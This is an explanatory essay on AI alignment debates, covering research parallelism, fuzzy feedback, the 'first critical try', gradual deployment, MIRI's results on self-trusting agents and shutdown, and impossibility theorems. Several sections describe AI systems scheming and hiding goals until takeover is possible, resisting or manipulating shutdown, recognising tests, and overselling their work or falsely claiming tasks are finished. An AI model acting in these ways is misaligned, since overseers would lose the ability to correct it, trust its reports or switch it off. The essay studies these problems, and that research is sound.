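Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later led work on language models at OpenAI, replied that Yudkowsky's argument about growth required too many things to be true at once. The value of the future must depend mainly on whether people get a friendly or an unfriendly AI, and the relevant work must already be under way. The outcome must depend on a theory of goal stability, serial depth must be the main obstacle to that theory, and a little extra growth must noticeably change how parallel the work is. Christiano gave each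 of these at most an even chance, and all of them together less than 1 percent. He also thought that any harm from growth would be tiny compared with benefits such as a lower risk of war.

Yudkowsky called this an "unpacking fallacy". Anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many conditions and ignoring the other routes, and he thought a person could have made the moon landing look impossible that way. He merged some of Christiano's conditions and gave his own odds:

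- 5 to 1 or 10 to 1 that the future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI;
- between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that Friendly AI involves insight-heavy problems that parallelise worse than makeshift unfriendly designs do;
- 10 to 1 or better that, if so, growth matters mainly through its effect on AI work.

These multiply to between 50 and 66 percent. Yudkowsky admitted that the claim about parallel work was the weak point, but he thought the case for the opposite claim was even weaker.

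These odds are intuitions about research that hardly anyone had started, so multiplying them settles little. Christiano made a better objection by comparing AI to a dam that is safe only if somebody understands it before it is built. Nobody would conclude that adding people to the project is dangerous because one of them might stumble on a makeshift way to build the dam. More researchers help in many other pictures of AI research, such as one where people have to compare several approaches in advance to find the good ones. But the dam comparison leaves out the race between AI companies. A company can profit from a system it doesn't understand, and its rivals may not wait for anyone to understand such systems.

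Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that economic growth has the opposite effect. If the population doesn't grow, economic growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done side by side, which helps the work that doesn't parallelise. In the model above, researchers who each work ten times as fast finish both problems in two years. If the tenfold increase comes from five times as many people working twice as fast, capability takes 3.6 years and safety 6.8. Grace's argument fits a world in which everybody gradually gets better tools, but it fits a boom in one field less well, because the money mostly brings in more people.

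Other participants questioned how fixed serial depth is. One observed that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks naturally sequential, and that mathematicians had opened up new areas quickly as a result. Another suggested bypassing the theory of stable self-improvement. If people could solve value transfer in a general enough way, the first Friendly AI could design a completely new successor and pass its values on to it.

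Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, rejects the idea that AI safety depends on a deep missing theory. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 essay on his blog Windows on Theory, he compares AI safety to computer security, where protection comes from many imperfect layers and no single insight solves the problem. Many teams can work on different layers at once, which counts against Yudkowsky's argument. But Barak's own examples suggest another kind of delay. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method of computing digital fingerprints for files, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Commercial aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold. In both cases, safety took a long time because people had to adopt good practices and find out what went wrong, not because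 they lacked a theorem. More staff can speed up that process only to a limited extent.

Serial depth is therefore an empirical matter, though hard to measure. If alignment methods improved roughly in step with the people and computing power put into them, Yudkowsky's claim would look wrong. It would look more plausible if the number of researchers kept rising while the central questions stayed open. Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that researchers still need ways to "productively scale up compute" into honesty, monitoring and following people's intentions. He expects this to take many rounds of experiments, and each round takes time even if no deep insight is missing.

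### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A researcher who wants a model to write better code can run the code to see whether it works, but there is no equivalent test for honesty, because the model's answers may be false in ways that the researcher can't detect. In a November 2024 essay on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, described this as a difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. People can check clearly whether someone has succeeded at a crisp task, such as winning a chess game, but success at a fuzzy task is a matter of judgement.

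In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike gave three examples of fuzzy questions: which of two replies is better or less offensive, whether a statement is true, and whether an AI agent harmed anybody during a long series of actions. He assumed that the truth is "out there somewhere", but that trainers usually have to rely on proxies for it, such as people's ratings. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, which also requires that human judgement of the task be systematically flawed. They think alignment research contains many such tasks, so they worry that errors will go unnoticed when AI does the research.

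Systematic flaws matter much more than random ones. If 100 people mark a model's answer out of 100, and each mark is off by about 10 points at random, the average is off by only about 1 point. But if they all also give confident-sounding answers 5 points too many, the average for those answers stays about 5 points too high however many people mark them. A model trained on these marks learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

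Something like this may already be happening. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that today's models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one researcher's experience, not a controlled test, but the pattern is what we would expect if training rewards work that looks good, since appearance and quality are easiest to confuse on large tasks.

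The contrast with capability research is one of degree. Capability researchers also need taste, for example in deciding which experiments to run, but they can usually find out later whether the resulting model is better at mathematics or programming. And some alignment work has become measurable. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike lists several areas where researchers now have a number to improve. One is weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model on the judgements of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI. The measure there is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

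PGR = (trained model's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60, the strong model could reach 80 and training gets it to 75, the PGR is 15/20, or 75 percent.

Anthropic measures the alignment of its finished models by automated auditing. An AI auditor receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people. The auditor tries to get the model to misbehave, and a separate AI judges the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect, but the best available. One imperfection is that a model may behave better because it recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers found that a set of training data was making one model much more alert to tests. When they removed the data, the resulting model was both less alert to tests and better behaved. This is a decent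 sign that, at least for that model, good results didn't merely come from recognising the tests.

These successes depend on people being able to read what the models write. Leike thinks that once models act in ways people can't follow, improving their alignment will be like trying to raise the score on a test that researchers can't inspect and only partly trust. He also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though they were the focus of its work on overseeing capable models for much of 2025. A reader replied that the problem isn't confined to a separate set of fuzzy tasks, because even writing a program involves dozens of judgement calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag. A flawed judge can therefore go wrong at any stage of work that seems clear-cut.

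Optimists answer that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, writes that "verification is much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of research and development. Leike makes the same claim for academic research, including alignment research, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The talk also includes a counterexample, which is that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. Anyone can invent a cipher, but confirming that it is secure requires ruling out attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Some alignment results are like mathematical proofs, which a reader can check line by line. But the claim that a model has no hidden goals is much more like the claim that a cipher is secure, so the general rule is less reassuring for the alignment claims with the highest stakes.

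Companies also face less market pressure to solve safety problems than to improve capabilities. A company with a weak model soon loses customers, but Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has less effect on the scientific one. Barak expects safety to matter more to customers as AI systems act more independently, though he doubts that markets will adjust in time. He adds that aviation engineers can track a single outcome, whether the plane landed safely, while a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. What companies report is consistent with weak pressure on safety. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that the leading laboratories consistently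 report capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank. However, they may have measured some of the missing results without publishing them.

Researchers can test the claim that alignment feedback is poor. One team could secretly plant a flaw in a model, and another could try to find it. If auditors reliably found such flaws, including in models more capable than themselves, the claim would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if test scores from before a model's release predicted the problems that users later encountered.

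### The single critical attempt

Both of these disadvantages would matter less if people had unlimited time and could recover from any mistake. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky traces most of the danger to the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI that is intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. In the edition on MIRI's site, he grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand. But he argues that if their method fails on the first critical try, nobody will survive to correct it.

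Yudkowsky and Soares return to this in "A Cursed Problem", the tenth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the passage quoted in Steven Adler's review of the book, they say the greatest difficulty is "the gap between before and after". Before the gap, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. After it, a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so it must never try. Engineers have to do all their testing before the gap, but the results have to hold after it.

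Yudkowsky gives several reasons why safety methods that work on weaker AIs might fail on more intelligent ones. Developers can only train an AI on situations where its mistakes are survivable, so its good behaviour has to carry over to situations unlike those in training. Some problems may also appear only when an AI is intelligent enough to notice options that a weaker one never considered. His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If that problem is about average in how early it appears, half of the alignment problems of superintelligence appear even later. Developers also can't rehearse the huge engineering task that he wants an aligned AI to perform, because they can't fail at it a thousand times first.

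Whether an AI would overthrow people if it could is especially hard to test. Developers can stage a fake opportunity and train the AI not to take it, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce local patches that would stop working once the AI became superintelligent. A scheming AI, one that strategically pursues a hidden goal, also has good reason to behave well as long as rebellion would fail.

Passing tests is evidence against scheming only if schemers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is scheming, and runs 500 independent tests. If a schemer gives itself away in 1 percent of tests, its chance of passing all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so a clean record lowers the developer's estimate from 50 percent to less than 1 percent. If a schemer never gives itself away, the estimate stays at 50 percent no matter how many tests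 the model passes.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching space probes and building nuclear reactors to show how hard it is to get something right the first time. Engineers can only approximate the atmosphere of Mars on Earth, and Adler mentions the Mars Polar Lander, which apparently crashed because of conditions its designers hadn't fully anticipated. The comparisons understate the difficulty. A space agency that loses a probe can pay for another, and nuclear scientists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control, whereas nobody knows at what point an AI becomes immensely dangerous.

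In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak complains that the book never mentions the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came home. This is fair, because we can't work out from a list of failures how often such projects fail. The accidents are still evidence that careful engineers can miss problems that appear only in real conditions. Adler considers whether we could watch for misalignment and switch the AI off before it can escape. The objection is that this safeguard would itself have to work on the first attempt that matters. Adler is torn about this objection, which is reasonable because a backup can reduce the risk without being perfect.

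### The case for gradual progress

Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn useful things from experiments and failures before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the need to succeed on the first critical try with an inability to learn beforehand. Yudkowsky concedes that weaker systems provide information, so the disagreement is about how much of it still applies to more capable systems.

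Christiano argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a sudden leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves. He expects early powerful AIs to carry out large projects by combining skills they learned on small tasks with quick feedback, without having to practise the whole project a thousand times. He also thinks that researchers can study deception in advance, and that later problems matter only if they solve it, at which point they can study those problems too.

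Christiano argues that an AI that hid its abilities would tend to lose out to one that used them, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things. But this only makes it hard to hide abilities, not motives. He accepts elsewhere in the same piece that, above some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would all behave well in training.

Barak rejects the sharp line between before and after. He imagines a sequence of models, each a little more capable than the last and each deployed in the real world. Researchers would then only have to generalise from the existing models to the next one, rather than from a chatbot to a world-conquering machine. He estimates that the length of the tasks AI can handle roughly quadruples every year. If a company released four models a year at that pace, each could handle tasks only about 1.4 times as long as its predecessor.

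For this sequence to end in an unforeseen disaster, some model would have to develop a hidden wish to take over, care about nothing else, identify with its successors and wait for one of them to act. Barak finds that very unlikely. He discusses an analogy in which people test a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of their town and then make him the real dictator of the country. Barak says there would actually be many Bobs, who would work their way up from intern to manager to mayor. They would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If people do fail, he expects it will be because they had many chances and missed them all.

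Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the gap lies between failures that people can observe and learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer". He argued that alignment methods still have to carry over from one to the other, however smoothly AI progresses. He is right that there is still a last step when progress is gradual, but that step is smaller. Whether it is small enough depends on when AI systems learn to hide their aims. Another commenter gave the clearest account of how Barak's plan could fail. Suppose that schemers above capability level X can reliably avoid detection, that they are willing to wait for one another, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, which differ from the others in being bad at hiding, and have to hope that their methods still work at Y. Every model between X and Y passes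 its tests, so researchers can't tell from smooth progress whether their methods are still working.

By 2026 many researchers had moved towards the gradual view. Leike wrote in January that the path to an AI able to do alignment research looked continuous, so his team could improve its safeguards alongside its models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and recover, since new models need enormous investment, improve slowly during training and have never given their makers a decisive advantage over everyone else. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic values "model organisms", real models that researchers deliberately make misbehave, because people can use them to test which remedies work.

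The same researchers mostly don't claim to have crossed the gap. In January, Leike described the field as still working "on easy mode", because people could understand what the models produced. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that once models are qualitatively very superhuman, "lots of stuff starts breaking down". Gradual progress so far is good evidence against a sudden leap from harmless to all-powerful, but weaker evidence about models whose work nobody can follow.

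Both sides make testable predictions. The case for iteration would be weaker if a new model were far more capable than the one before it, or if a safety method that had worked for several generations failed without warning in the next. Researchers could also build model organisms with hidden aims at increasing levels of ability and record how often auditors catch them. A catch rate that stayed high would favour Barak, while one that fell towards zero well before the models became dangerous would favour Yudkowsky. In March 2026 Barak wrote that the absence of significant scheming or collusion was perhaps the best news in AI safety, because it lets developers use models to monitor one another. He added that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

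Barak asked his critics whether any evidence from current AI would change their expectations. One said it would if models almost never failed at alignment tasks within their abilities, with practically no deleted codebases, improper refusals or lies in their written reasoning. The critic wanted developers to achieve this before making more capable models, arguing that if a plan doesn't fully work in easy cases, there is little reason to be confident in it in hard ones.

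## Mathematical results on stable goals and shutdown

MIRI's researchers hoped to replace part of this argument with proof. They simplified two questions until they could state them exactly: whether an AI that rewrites itself will keep its goals, and whether it will let people switch it off. In both cases the most natural design failed. The proofs are about idealised agents, so it is much less certain how far they apply to the systems companies now build.

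### An agent that has to trust its own proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled an agent that approves the construction of agents very like itself with similar goals. They called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats in each generation, like tiles on a floor.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give a shorter version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a safe default, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that nobody fully trusts. If the component proposes an action and supplies a valid proof that the action's expected value is at least as high as the default's, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the default.

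Now suppose the proposed action is to install a successor with the same design. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, since a better reasoner will think of things that the agent hasn't. But it can read the successor's program and try to argue as follows:

1. The successor will either follow its default or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. If it has proved that an action is at least as good, then the action is at least as good.
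3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its default.

People accept the second step automatically because they believe the proof system is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but the agent has to prove that step inside its own system. If T is the system and φ is the claim about the action, T must prove the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ".

Kurt Gödel's 1931 work showed that a consistent system T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. When φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the sentence is equivalent to "T never proves 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent, and T can't prove its own consistency. Martin Löb extended the result in 1955 with Löb's theorem, which shows that T can prove the sentence for a given φ only if it can already prove φ.

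The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then φ". Assume that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ". T can then prove that if it proves L, it also proves that it has proved L, and that combining these two results gives a proof of φ. By the assumption, φ then follows. T has therefore proved "if T proves L, then φ", which is L itself, and so T also proves φ.

If T trusted its own proofs about every action the successor might take, it would prove that each action is at least as good as the default, however foolish the action. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the default would then be the worst of all possible policies. To avoid this, an agent can't rely on that trust to approve a successor that reasons just as it does. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem also has a version for reasoners with limited time and memory, so the difficulty doesn't come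 from assuming an infinitely powerful computer.

### What the remedies cost

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. Let T0 be standard set theory, let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites, the successor uses T0 and cannot approve another in this way.

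Starting at a higher level only delays running out of levels, though the delay may be long enough. An agent that started at level one billion could make the billion self-modifications that MIRI worried about in its five theses. But its designers would have to choose the number of levels in advance, and each generation would be unable to prove some things that its parent could. Fallenstein and Soares found this unsatisfactory.

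Letting the agent assume its own soundness is worse. Suppose its only goal is to press a button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the press will happen later still. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button. MIRI called this the procrastination paradox.

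An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete that argument, so it presses the button at once. The obstacle that blocks harmless rewrites also blocks this faulty reasoning, and it is hard to remove one effect without the other. Christiano and others tried to avoid the obstacle by replacing proofs with probabilities, but the procrastination paradox reappeared in almost the same form.

Fallenstein found a better compromise, an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each can trust the next. An agent that moves along the sequence can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. However, each system can trust the next only on claims that something checkable holds at every time, such as "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" for every t. The claim that the agent will eventually press the button doesn't have this form, so the agent can't use the sequence to justify procrastinating.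 Fallenstein and Soares showed how to put an ordinary goal, a high total of future rewards, into the required form, provided that later rewards count for less and the agent can compute the quantities involved.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to sketch proofs about agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent does whatever it would have committed to doing before it learned what situation it was in. The proofs aim to show that, under certain assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers an action that would modify it.

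The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. One rules out situations in which the agent fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses a red or a green button twice and can't remember its first choice. It wins $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it makes each choice separately and thinks it will pick red the other time with probability q, then green has an expected value of $10(1 − q) and red has an expected value of $5q. Whenever q is above 2/3 it picks red, and if it reasons the same way both times, it wins $5 instead of $10. This agent would have a good reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to exclude it.

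Demski and colleagues also assume that each self-modification changes only one response and can't set off others, and that the agent knows how valuable its best later action will be before it knows which action that is. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that such theorems are a long way from giving practical advice. Even a perfect theorem of this kind would show only that an agent's goals last, and terrible goals could last as reliably as good ones.

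People may not need the machine to trust itself. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that advances in program verification and language models make it worth returning to self-modifying systems, provided every change comes with a proof. This looks feasible for a property that must hold at every step, such as never sending data outside a closed network. The designers can require each new version to preserve both the property and the proof checker, and then only the designers need to trust the proof system. But they still have to state the property formally, and nobody knows how to do that for "good for people".

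### The shutdown problem

Stable goals are dangerous if they are wrong. An agent that maximises almost anything has a reason to stop people from changing its goals or turning it off, because either would make it achieve less of its current goals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a "corrigible" AI, which tolerates or assists its makers' corrections. It would let them alter it or switch it off, and it would not deceive or manipulate them. It would also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any agents it built would have to be corrigible too.

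"Corrigibility" studied the crudest kind of correction, a shutdown button. In its model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The aim was to find a utility function, the score that the agent tries to maximise, that would make it shut down when the button was pressed, without trying to prevent or cause a press. The agent also had to pass this obedience on to anything it built, and otherwise do its ordinary task.

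Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to continuing to run and 4 to shutting down. If there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button, its expected utility is 7. If it loses only 1 by jamming the button, it ends up with 9, so it jams the button. If the designers respond by raising the utility of shutdown to 15, the agent's expected utility becomes 12.5, and it would give up as much as 2.5 to guarantee that the button is pressed. If it can't reach the button, it might do something alarming to make the programmers press it.

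Neither incentive exists if shutting down is worth exactly 10, so the obvious remedy is to pay the agent 10 − 4 = 6 when it shuts down. (The payment is an addition to its score.) Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had explored this idea with a person who keeps a finger on a detonator in case the AI turns against humanity. Soares and colleagues defined the payment for each first action a as

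f(a) = (expected value of a if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown value of a if somebody does).

With this added utility, the agent shuts down when it should. It also provably won't accept even the smallest loss in its ordinary task just to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed.

The agent also won't accept even the smallest loss to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. Making the machinery obey the off switch takes extra work, which lowers the value of the agent's ordinary task from 10 to 9.9. If the agent skips that work, a shutdown would leave the machinery running out of control, which the designers have scored at −1,000.

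| | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown value before payment | Payment | Shutdown value after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery obeys the switch | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Machinery ignores the switch | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent picks the machinery that ignores the switch because doing so gains it 0.1. The compensation offsets any harm a shutdown would do, so the agent has no reason to avoid that harm. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the gain and however great the harm.

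The payment can also lead the agent to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the payment makes a shutdown worth 10 too. The agent builds the arm because it scores a shutdown after tails as highly as heads. The paper suggests that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this flaw, but that the failure to maintain the button would be harder to fix. Armstrong's own version avoids the maintenance failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and can lead it to take bad gambles.

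Two simpler proposals don't help much. Designers could penalise deception, but an agent that still gains from misleading them will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared this to a toaster that burns bread, which shouldn't be fixed by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Designers could also make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it learns from people. But if they tell it to learn what gives people the most internal satisfaction, it may learn which drugs work best and then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

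*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasises that these results follow straightforwardly from maximising expected utility, without peculiar assumptions about agents. They therefore apply to a very wide class of agents. However, Soares and colleagues proved only that particular formulas fail, not that a corrigible agent is impossible, and they suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

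### Giving up a complete ranking

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley generalized the difficulty by proving three theorems about agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions. Such agents will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The more patient they are, meaning the more they care about later results, the more they will sacrifice. This is a problem because patience also makes an agent useful on long projects.

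One natural assumption to give up is completeness, which means that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time before shutting down. Lacking a preference differs from the indifference that a payment of 6 produces. An agent that is indifferent between two outcomes worth 10 each will choose one of them as soon as it is worth 10.1, whereas an agent with no preference between running for a day and running for a year still has none after the year gets slightly better.

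Suppose such an agent can jam its shutdown button, which would make a long run much more likely but lower the utility of any run by 1. The agent compares only runs of the same length, and jamming makes runs of every length worse, so it leaves the button alone. In 2025 Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, an agent of this kind maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is.

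This approach handles resistance to shutdown better than the payment does, because it doesn't depend on an exact balance. It does less to keep the shutdown button working, because an agent that ignores the chance of an early shutdown seems to have no reason to spend resources on repairs. Designers would have to give it a reason separately. They would also have to train the preferences into a large model and make them last. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, which is much easier.

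In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose the opposite, an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. If it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down rather than harm anyone, so its escape would serve as a tripwire. The danger, as when shutdown was worth 15, is that an AI that can't reach the switch may manipulate or threaten people into using it. Goldstein and Robinson think this danger is not so serious. They may be right about an AI with easy access to its own switch, but such an AI has little reason to do any work before shutting itself down.

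### Claims that alignment is impossible

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026), who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argued in November that even if people could agree on what an AI should do, nobody could generally guarantee that it would do it. He relies partly on theorems from computer science.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues showed in 2021 that no program can decide, for every sufficiently expressive AI, whether an action will cause harm. Suppose a perfect harm detector existed. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P and does something harmful if P ever stops. The second program would cause harm exactly when P stops, so the detector would also reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every P.

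The theorem rules out only a harm detector that handles every possible program, always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. It doesn't rule out a safe system, because a developer doesn't need such a detector. Despite Turing's theorem, programmers can write programs that stop, and prove that they stop, because they choose what to write. In the same way, a developer could build only systems that a limited checker can approve. This would reject some safe systems, but it would not let a dangerous one through by mistake.

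Großmann reports a 2026 result by Ayushi Agarwal that is closer to modern AI. Agarwal showed that checking an alignment property over all possible inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, in which information flows in one direction only. NP-hard means roughly that no known method is fast in every case. A network with 300 simple on-off units can have up to 2^300 patterns of activity, far too many to check one at a time. For architectures that can run any program, no general method for checking this exists. Agarwal also showed that a finite number of tests can't generally certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that particular networks and properties may be easy to verify. The limit on testing is more worrying because companies judge their models by testing them.

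Sarah Ball and colleagues proved in 2026 that some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. They built these models for the proof, so ordinary models may not have the same weakness. But the result means outside filters can't be a general substitute for a model that is safe in itself, especially if somebody wants to hide something in the model.

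Großmann replies that worst cases are the right standard for a general guarantee, and that near-perfect behaviour may not be enough at scale. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times in a billion. That would be a nuisance if the failures were wrong answers, but even one successful takeover would be too many. He also considers a proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a model of the world, a statement of what counts as safe and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Its guarantees depend on the model of the world being accurate, which is a strong assumption in open environments.

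Großmann's title suggests more than his argument supports. He grants that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but denies that success can be guaranteed under open-ended ones. Yudkowsky had already set provable alignment aside in *AGI Ruin*, where he counted a fair chance of some survivors as success. None of these theorems rules out meeting that standard. Großmann's other claims, that human values keep shifting and that well-behaved AIs can do harm as a group, are serious but not mathematical.

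### Proof-based agents and trained networks

The AI systems that companies now build are trained neural networks. They act without first finding a proof, and nobody can find a list of axioms or a utility function inside them. Fallenstein and Soares knew that their agents were unrealistic, but they thought that an AI would still use formal proofs when it needed great confidence about a successor's code, and that similar problems of self-reference would appear in systems that don't use proofs. The procrastination paradox returns in Christiano's probabilistic system, which supports their view. The 2025 theorems count somewhat against it, because they show that at least some idealised agents avoid the Löbian obstacle.

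The shutdown results probably matter more in practice because they don't require an agent to use a proof system, only to pursue a goal consistently enough to resemble a utility maximiser. Experiments are needed to determine how closely trained models fit that description.

People disputed the importance of self-modification even while MIRI was concentrating on it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt pointed out that human brains have no small central core whose failure ruins everything, and doubted that safety depends mainly on formal proof. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, thought an AI could safely contain a visual system that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky accepted this, as long as the opaque part only formed beliefs and had no control over how the system rewrote itself. He worried that any single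 self-modification could permanently distort the AI's purpose.

How much this matters depends on the number of modifications. If there are a billion independent changes, the risk from each can be no more than about one in ten billion for the goals to have a 90 percent chance of staying intact. Ordinary testing won't show that a risk is that low. If there are only five changes, a 2 percent risk from each gives about the same 90 percent chance.

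Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, suggested that a Friendly AI could pass its values to a new successor instead of rewriting itself, and that this might need to happen only a few times. He thought MIRI should prioritize value transfer over stable self-modification. Value transfer seemed harder to him because it was more philosophical, and the world has less spare philosophical talent than technical talent. He also thought that people would certainly have to solve value transfer but might never need a theory of stable self-modification, and that progress on value transfer would be less useful to anyone building an unfriendly AI.

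This argument has held up over time. Developers usually produce a new generation by training another model, and they have to instill the intended values each time. MIRI's theory would become more relevant if AI systems began to redesign themselves continually and people checked only a small share of the changes.

### Why MIRI changed direction

In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be dealing with Friendly AI, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He meant the theorems for a team that took safety seriously from the start, and had never had much hope of handing them to a careless project that was about to finish an AGI. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, added that technical work attracted better researchers and more academic interest, and might teach MIRI something about strategy. But he predicted that the quickest route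 to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", which is very unlike the systems that MIRI's mathematics describes.

The leading companies did take a similar route. MIRI reported at the end of 2020 that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had not made enough progress. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had become more doubtful that alignment research could succeed in time unless governments slowed AI down. By 2026, in a statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI held that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until somebody solves the alignment problem.

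MIRI made this change because it expected capable AI to arrive before people solved the problem. It still thought the problem was solvable, and no theorem had shown otherwise. Its slow progress is good evidence that this mathematical approach takes a long time, but weaker evidence about alignment research on trained models, which has far more people and lets them test their ideas on working systems.

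## Arguments over whether an AGI could solve alignment quickly

MIRI responded to the shortage of time by calling for a halt to AI development. Many researchers at the leading companies would rather have AI systems do the alignment research. That would satisfy Good's proviso that the machine tell people how to keep it under control, but people would need some reason to believe it.

### The bootstrapping proposal

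Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, made the proposal in his 2022 essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*. A minimal viable product is the simplest version of something that is good enough to use. Leike thought that a permanent solution to alignment might be beyond human researchers, so he suggested the smaller goal of building an AI that is aligned enough, and good enough at research, to help align more capable AIs.

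This AI wouldn't have to be cleverer than the best people in the field, because it could work faster and a company could run many copies of it. Leike wrote that alignment had more good ideas than people to pursue them, and that automation would let a laboratory make progress by buying more computing power. In 2023 OpenAI set up its short-lived "Superalignment" team around this plan. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team hoped to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

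The speed of each copy matters as well as the number of copies. An AI that thought 50 times as fast as a person could do the 25 years of indivisible work in Soares's example in six months, provided the work required only thinking and no waiting for experiments to finish.

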